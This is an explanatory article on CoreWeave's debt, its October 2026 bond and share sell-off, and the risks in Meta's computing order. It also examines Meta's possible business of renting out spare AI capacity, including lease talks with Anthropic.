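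| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |

CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million before interest, but its interest expense was about four times as large. The company expects to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

At the end of September, CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt. Lenders can claim $41.6 billion of that from the company as a whole, and the debt costs 7.9 percent a year on average, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). That is close to the 8 percent assumed for CoreWeave's capital in the cost comparison with Meta. The assumption may be a little low, because shareholders normally expect a higher return than lenders.

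The backlog grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. Meta's two disclosed orders make up at most 27 percent of it.

CoreWeave plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. In the third quarter, its operations brought in just under $2 billion of cash, and it paid $9.4 billion for equipment. Without $2.1 billion in advance payments from customers, its operations would have used slightly more cash than they brought in.

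### The October sell-off

On October 14, 2026, CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5 percent. The next day, the yield on the notes it sold in April passed 16 percent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). A bond's yield is the yearly return for someone who buys it at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. At a 16 percent yield, a buyer would pay roughly 79 cents for each dollar CoreWeave promised to repay in 2031. The average yield on risky corporate bonds that week was 8.41 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026).

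The annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to about 10 percent of the insured amount. BNN Bloomberg equated that with a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. The true chance was probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the price of insurance reflects only expected losses. Sellers also charge for taking on risk, especially in a panic.

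No single event clearly caused the fall. Phillips and Peck (2026) noted in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that US inflation had come in higher than expected that morning, which pushed up interest rates generally. Several AI companies had also delayed their stock market listings. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told them that investors disliked risky debt that companies would have to refinance at "punishingly high rates".

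At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $6.7 billion of principal due in 2026 and $4.3 billion due in 2027, not counting what it borrowed in 2026. The sell-off made it much more expensive for CoreWeave to replace its existing notes, though it did not raise the interest on them.

Michael Intrator, the chief executive, told staff in a memo that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally". The shares kept falling and lost more than 40 percent in October. By November 10 the company's market value was $27 billion, well below its debt, according to trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026).

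### Who will pay for 2027?

In November, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". Holders of unsecured debt have a claim on the company but not on particular machines, so they charge higher interest. Agrawal still projected up to $5 billion of new parent-level debt over that period, which leaves some room to borrow if yields fall.

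CoreWeave can still borrow against good contracts. It planned another loan of this kind within weeks and expected an investment-grade rating. The yield discussed in early talks was 7 to 7.5 percent, about half that of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. CoreWeave had not named the customer whose contract would back the loan. Meta's new order would be suitable, but so would a contract with Microsoft.

Paying 7 to 7.5 percent instead of 5.9 percent on a loan of $8.5 billion would add roughly $90 million to $140 million a year in interest. That is small compared with the $3.5 billion a year Meta would pay on average over six years, but it could take a quarter or more of CoreWeave's profit on the order if that profit is 10 percent, as assumed earlier. The October sell-off therefore makes Meta's order less profitable for CoreWeave, but not impossible to finance.

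Intrator told analysts that most of the money for 2027 would come from customers paying in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia, with a "limited amount" from other outside investors, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the following three months. More than $3 billion of that was for machines already running, and CoreWeave could spend that money on new ones. But $9 billion is slightly less than it paid for equipment in the third quarter alone, so it would need similar sums repeatedly to keep building at that pace.

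### Is Meta paying early?

Neither company has said that Meta paid CoreWeave in advance. CoreWeave has not named the customers behind the $9 billion, though Intrator has said that customers usually help pay for expansion in advance. The 2023 agreement allows for prepaid fees, since it sets out when Meta can recover them. Meta has also set aside $5 billion in cash under a purchase agreement with an unnamed supplier, but it has not described that money as a prepayment.

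If Meta is among the customers paying early, it is in effect lending to CoreWeave. It would have a right to a refund if CoreWeave failed to deliver, but in a bankruptcy it might have to wait alongside other unsecured creditors and recover only part of what it paid. Meta may accept that risk if paying early gets it machines sooner or at a lower price.

### Power, buildings and chips

At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave had more than 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract and a little over 1.7 gigawatts in use. During the third quarter, it signed for more than 900 megawatts but brought only about 200 into use. At that rate, it would need more than three and a half years to bring the rest of its contracted power into use. At its average rate for the first nine months of the year, about 280 megawatts a quarter, it would need two and a half years.

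Meta's order, estimated earlier at 270 megawatts, would use about as much power as CoreWeave adds in three months at the faster rate. But other customers are waiting too. In November CoreWeave raised its forecasts for revenue, profit and spending, but kept its forecast for year-end power in service at just over 1.85 gigawatts. Global Data Center Hub concluded that the better revenue forecast came from higher prices and a different mix of business, not from additional power.

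Chips currently look like a smaller problem than buildings. CoreWeave brought equipment deliveries forward in the third quarter, so it spent $14.5 billion instead of the $13.5 billion maximum it had forecast. It also had several Vera Rubin racks running together. But early chips help a customer only if a powered building is ready for them, and until one is, CoreWeave pays interest on equipment that earns no revenue.

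CoreWeave has already had one serious delay of this kind. In 2025 an outside developer fell behind on a data center, and CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. It also cut planned capital expenditure from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer accepted later delivery and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract.

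*Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* identifies that customer as OpenAI, based on the loan that its contract secured. The lenders also had to adjust. On December 31, 2025, they reduced the cash the subsidiary had to hold in the spring and postponed the first test of its income against its debt payments until October 2027. CoreWeave's parent company had guaranteed that loan in full, but gave only a narrow guarantee on the loan secured by Meta's contract. The Meta subsidiary's lenders have little else to fall back on, so they might be less patient.

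Like CoreWeave, other neoclouds have late buildings. In autumn 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had tightened its supervision of some neocloud projects, according to Trend, though the report did not single out CoreWeave.

### How serious are the doubts?

Analysts at the investment bank Truist argued that the fears about financing were exaggerated because rising prices and larger prepayments were making AI cloud companies less dependent on outside money. CoreWeave's managers said prices had risen by about 25 percent across its products in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter. Customers were paying 30 to 50 percent more for chips from two older Nvidia generations, Ampere and Hopper, than in the second quarter. If those prices last, CoreWeave's machines will be worth more as collateral and easier to rent out again when the first contracts end.

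Intrator mainly argues that CoreWeave spends money only after a customer has signed. Meta is a creditworthy customer, rated A1 by Moody's. Nvidia gives CoreWeave some further protection by agreeing to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others. That order is worth $6.3 billion and runs until April 2032, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Nvidia also invested $2 billion in CoreWeave's shares in January 2026. But a downturn that left CoreWeave with machines it couldn't rent would also hurt Nvidia's business, which makes this support less reliable.

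The doubters accept that demand is strong. One analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even after the good third quarter. *CoreWeave gets Ba3 CFR from Moody’s, $1.5bn senior unsecured notes rated B1* reports that Moody's had rated the parent below investment grade in 2025, citing high debt and dependence on two customers for 77 percent of 2024 revenue. New customers have since reduced that dependence, but some of them, such as OpenAI and Cohere, have no credit rating. Part of the recent price increase comes from a shortage of computing and may disappear once more data centers open.

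*Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* argues that each loan secured on a strong contract gives its lenders the first claim on that customer's fees, which leaves less of the dependable income for the parent company's shareholders and unsecured lenders. The blog's author wants CoreWeave's securities to fall in price, but the loan terms support this argument.

The same terms are fairly reassuring for Meta. Lenders to the CoreWeave subsidiary that serves Meta have first claim on the cash Meta pays, and they recover their money only if the subsidiary's machines keep running. Most of the doubts are about what CoreWeave's shareholders and unsecured lenders will receive. Those doubts matter to Meta chiefly because the parent company has to pay the staff who run the machines and find the money for machines it has not yet bought.

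### What would a late delivery cost Meta?

Meta would probably pay nothing for machines it had not received. If all 270 megawatts arrived six months late, CoreWeave would lose about $1.7 billion in fees at the rent estimated earlier, or receive them later if the contract's end date also moved.

Meta would find it hard to rent the same capacity elsewhere for those six months. If market prices are now 37 percent above what it agreed to pay in March, in line with the increases CoreWeave reported, the replacement would cost about $2.4 billion. Meta would have to pay the extra $650 million or so itself, because the 2023 agreement does not normally let it claim the cost of a replacement. A supplier might also refuse to rent out so many machines for only half a year.

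The settlement OpenAI accepted, a later end date, would suit Meta badly. Meta would lose six months of new chips in 2027, when it expects to be short of computing capacity, and gain six months of aging ones in 2033, when its own new data centers should be open. Meta would more likely delay some products or limit their use, and reserve its own machines for the most valuable work.

### What if CoreWeave defaults?

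Missing a debt payment would not shut down CoreWeave's computers. A large US company that cannot pay its debts usually files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while it negotiates with its creditors. Most likely, Meta would keep paying for the machines it was already using and they would keep running. Repairs and support might get worse if experienced staff left.

CoreWeave's Meta subsidiary has some protection from trouble at its parent. According to the blog's reading of the loan agreement, CoreWeave could default on its own bank credit without automatically putting the subsidiary's loan in default. But the subsidiary currently relies on CoreWeave's employees and software to run its machines, and a new operator would need time to take over.

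Bankruptcy would also weaken Meta's contractual rights. The 2023 agreement lets Meta leave if CoreWeave becomes insolvent, but US bankruptcy law often stops customers from using such clauses. CoreWeave could ask the court for permission to abandon contracts that no longer suited it. If rents had risen far above the price Meta agreed to in 2026, CoreWeave might want to rent the machines to someone else. Meta could claim damages but might receive only part of them. The lenders accepted a low rate because Meta was the customer, so they would have reason to object to CoreWeave abandoning the contract.

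A default before delivery would be worse for Meta, because it could leave the company up to 270 megawatts short. Meta's own sites would help little in 2027, because the Lebanon site is not due to open until the end of that year at the earliest, and Meta has presumably already planned how to use it. The CoreWeave order allowed at least nine months between signing and the reported start, so a replacement of the same size would probably take about as long, and longer if the new supplier had no building ready. Meta has also agreed to buy capacity that Nebius is building, but only what other customers don't take.

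If CoreWeave failed, the difficulty of replacing its capacity would depend on the reason. If demand for AI had collapsed, Meta could find spare machines quickly and cheaply, and might not need them. If CoreWeave had run out of affordable credit while demand stayed high, every other supplier would probably be full, and Meta might do better to rescue its order than to replace it. The chips for 270 megawatts would cost about $10.8 billion, and Meta had $82.4 billion of cash and securities at the end of September. It could pay CoreWeave in advance, or buy the chips itself and pay CoreWeave only to house and run them.

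## Why would a company that rents capacity also sell it?

A company short of computing capacity can still gain by renting some out if a customer will pay more than the company's own least valuable uses are worth. That is the most likely reason for Meta's interest in selling, though Meta may also be preparing a full cloud business. Bloomberg reported on July 1, 2026, that Meta was planning to sell excess capacity. Two weeks later, Meta was reported to be in talks with the AI company Anthropic about a lease worth up to $10 billion. It is unclear whether those talks had produced a contract by December.

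### From a fallback to a plan

Zuckerberg discussed the idea at Meta's annual shareholder meeting in May. TechRadar reported that he called a cloud business "definitely on the table" if Meta ended up with a surplus, and that outside companies were approaching Meta almost every week.

In their July 1 report, *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute*, Griffin and Wagner went further, writing that Meta was developing a business to sell access to both computing power and AI models. They also quoted an earlier remark by Zuckerberg that Meta had not sold capacity because it thought it had a use for the capacity. He said selling was an option if Meta ever felt it had "overbuilt", and that this was part of what gave him the confidence to invest.

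According to Fierce Network's *Meta is building a cloud business to sell excess compute capacity*, the excess capacity would come from Meta Compute, the construction program Meta launched in January. Meta might sell access to its models or to "bare metal" machines, on which customers run their own software.

Meta's shares gained 9 percent on the day of the report, according to *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (Deutscher, 2026). By early afternoon in New York, CoreWeave's shares had fallen 10.8 percent and Nebius's 12.4 percent, according to *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (The News International, 2026). Investors feared that Meta would spend less with both companies and also compete with them. On July 9, Zuckerberg said an AI cloud business "makes sense" for Meta, according to Dina.

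### The talks with Anthropic

The New York Times first reported the Anthropic talks on July 17. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had proposed the lease in June, and Meta was still considering it, according to a summary by Quartz (2026). Reuters's own source also valued the deal at up to $10 billion over two years and said Anthropic would pay monthly.

In CNN's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure*, Duffy reported that a source confirmed early talks but called any specific figures speculative. The evidence for the talks is therefore strong, but the $10 billion figure is less certain.

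Anthropic had already agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its Colossus data center (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute*). The Meta lease would average at most $417 million a month, a third as much.

Even so, it would be a large block of capacity. CoreWeave's rent in spring was an estimated $12.9 million per megawatt-year, and at that rate $5 billion a year would pay for about 390 megawatts. If prices have since risen by 37 percent, as CoreWeave's reported increases suggest, it would pay for about 280. Either way, Meta would be renting out at least as much capacity as the roughly 270 megawatts its $21 billion CoreWeave order is likely to provide.

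### What Zuckerberg said on July 29

On Meta's July call with investors, Zuckerberg said the company was getting many offers for its computing capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He did not say who had made the offers or how large the premium was. Some premium is normal, since Meta itself probably pays CoreWeave about 22 percent more than it would cost to own the same machines. The offers are remarkable only if their premium was well above that.

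He expected a much higher profit margin from "selling intelligence", meaning products that use Meta's models, such as business agents and paid access to Muse. He said it would be "foolish to basically just sell all of the compute" for a quick profit when Meta could build something more valuable on top of it. But he also didn't want to work only on long-term projects without testing existing markets.

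Renting out bare machines is the safer of these businesses because customers pay whether or not their own products succeed, whereas Meta earns money from a model only if people choose it over its rivals. Meta itself buys AI tokens from other companies, and Susan Li told investors on the same call that these payments had helped push up its expenses.

### What had Meta launched or signed?

By the end of July, Meta was selling access to a model, Muse Spark 1.1, but had not announced a service for renting out machines. Developers could pay to send requests to the model from their own software through Meta's application programming interface (API). Developers in the United States could also reach it through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

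Press accounts made the plan to rent out machines sound more definite than Meta did. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* that Zuckerberg had confirmed plans to enter the cloud business. But according to Meta's transcript, he spoke of "potentially selling compute directly" and promised more details soon.

In August, Anthropic signed a $10 billion computing contract with Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week earlier. The contract lasts six years, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026), so it averages about $1.7 billion a year, compared with up to $5 billion under the lease discussed with Meta. It is too small to have replaced the Meta lease, and it doesn't show that the talks with Meta had failed.

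Meta's own need for computing capacity also grew in the autumn. Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* reported that more than 10 million people set up Meta's Muse agent in about six weeks. That may have reduced the capacity Meta was willing to rent out.

### How can Meta be short of capacity and still have some to sell?

According to Meta's corrected transcript, Li told investors in July that the company was "supply constrained", meaning that it had too few machines for all its profitable uses of computing. On the call she said "demand" instead of "supply", which would have meant the opposite.

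Meta can be short of computing capacity overall and still have machines that are in the wrong place or available at the wrong time. A new building may add a hundred megawatts within a few months, while the work for it grows gradually. Some capacity may also be too far from Meta's users for urgent work, or lack the network links that a large training run needs.

Meta may also have little important work for its older chips while its teams wait for the latest systems. Another company whose software already runs well on the older chips might want to rent them.

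A company may rent out machines even when it has enough work to keep them all busy. Suppose Meta owns machines that cost $10.5 million per megawatt-year, and its least valuable job on them is worth $12 million. The job is worth doing, but if another company offers $18 million for the same machines, Meta does better to postpone the job and rent them out. As the market price rises, more of Meta's own work is worth less than the rent, so a severe shortage can lead a company to sell capacity that it would otherwise have used.

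To choose well between using its computing capacity and selling it, Meta has to know what each use is worth. Zuckerberg said in July that Meta expected to charge businesses for more of its AI products based on the results they achieve. Over time, this would let Meta auction its computing capacity, much as it already auctions ad space. The resulting prices would make it easier to compare Meta's own uses with an outside offer.

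### A one-year lease, worked through

Suppose Meta has a new block of 100 megawatts ready at the start of 2027, with chips that will last six years. Owning and running it costs $10.5 million per megawatt-year. In 2027, Meta has only low-priority work for the block, worth $12 million per megawatt. From 2028, it needs the block for a new product worth $30 million per megawatt-year. Another company offers to rent the block for 2027 at $18 million per megawatt. Serving that customer would cost Meta $100 million in security, support and moving work back afterward. The owning cost is the earlier estimate, the rent is close to that estimate after CoreWeave's price increases, and the other figures are invented.

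| Use of the block in 2027 | Result in 2027, after $1.05 billion of owning costs | Result for 2027–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta leaves it idle | -$1.05 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Meta runs low-priority work | $0.15 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Meta rents it out for one year | $0.65 billion | $10.4 billion |

In all three cases, Meta uses the block itself from 2028 and earns $9.75 billion over five years. Renting it out in 2027 earns $0.5 billion more than using it for low-priority work.

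The result depends on getting the machines back on time. If the customer insisted on two years at the same rent, Meta would receive $1.8 billion in 2028 but give up work worth $3 billion. Over the two years, the lease would leave Meta $0.7 billion worse off than keeping the block. To break even, it would need a rent of $21.5 million per megawatt-year.

The reported two-year term would therefore suit Meta only if it did not urgently need the machines in either year, or if Anthropic paid a very high price. Li told investors that Meta generally values near-term capacity more than later capacity, so it has a reason to demand a high rent for a lease that starts soon.

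### Overcommitment, scarcity or a new business?

Commentators debated whether the July report meant that Meta was looking for a way to earn back its heavy spending or that competition in cloud computing was changing more broadly, according to *Meta's alleged turn from AI buyer to seller raises new questions* (Hsiao, 2026). Mark Douglas, who runs the television advertising company MNTN, was skeptical of the plan (Gioino, 2026).

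| Explanation | What Meta would do if it were true |
|---|---|
| Meta has committed to more capacity than it can use | Accept rents near or below its costs, sign few new contracts and cut its spending forecasts |
| Meta is making money from a shortage | Rent out limited blocks for short periods at high prices, then take them back |
| Meta is building a lasting cloud business | Build capacity for customers, publish prices, hire sales and support staff, and renew leases |

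The evidence that Meta has overcommitted is weak so far. Stan reported the Crusoe deals less than two weeks before Bloomberg reported the plan to sell, and Meta was negotiating more rentals in December. A company with too many machines would not normally keep renting more. But most of the capacity Meta has ordered will arrive in 2027 or later, so a surplus could still appear then.

Pressure on Meta's cash is a better reason to sell capacity than a surplus would be. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can earn money from new data centers quickly by renting them out, as Roytburg pointed out, while Meta has to wait for its own products to bring in revenue. A lease worth $5 billion a year would bring in $1.25 billion a quarter, only about 2 percent of Meta's revenue but more than half of its negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Li said selling capacity could help Meta pay for its construction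 more efficiently.

The known facts best support the explanation that Meta would lease out capacity because scarcity made it profitable. Anthropic approached Meta, the proposed lease was short, and Zuckerberg said the offers were above cost. Li also wanted Meta to stay "nimble" so it would have computing capacity when needed, which suggests Meta would want its machines back.

Meta could still build a lasting business from such leases. Zuckerberg said he expected to "grow a large business serving large customers", but that business includes agents, programming tools and access to models as well as machine rentals. If Meta mostly sells access to Muse, it will compete more directly with Anthropic and OpenAI than with CoreWeave. The clearest sign of a threat to CoreWeave would be a Meta data center built specifically to rent machines to other companies.

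### Can CoreWeave safely supply a possible competitor?

CoreWeave already rents to companies that compete with it, including Microsoft. If Meta starts selling capacity, it will still owe CoreWeave just as much under its existing orders, which run until 2031 and 2032. CoreWeave's risk is that Meta will order less or decline to renew.

Meta would also be a small competitor at first. The lease discussed with Anthropic might cover 280 to 390 megawatts, while CoreWeave had more than 1,700 in use at the end of September. As long as demand for capacity exceeds supply, both companies can find customers.

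Meta's main advantage would be its cheaper borrowing. At a rent of $11.6 million per megawatt-year, CoreWeave would only just cover its estimated costs, while Meta would earn about $1.1 million. Meta would spend some of that on support staff and software it doesn't yet have. Zuckerberg acknowledged that selling such services to large companies would be "somewhat of a new muscle" for Meta.

The capacity Meta might sell appears to be its own. Meta would need CoreWeave's approval to rent out CoreWeave's machines, but it probably wouldn't need approval to move some of its own work onto them and rent out the Meta machines this frees up. CoreWeave's capacity would then indirectly help Meta compete with CoreWeave, though neither company has described such a plan.

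If demand fell, CoreWeave would face both dangers at once. Meta would need fewer rented machines, and it might also rent out its own idle ones at low prices. CoreWeave would then lose new orders from one of its largest customers while that customer pushed down the rent CoreWeave could charge everyone else. Because of its debts, CoreWeave would find a long price war much harder to survive than Meta would.
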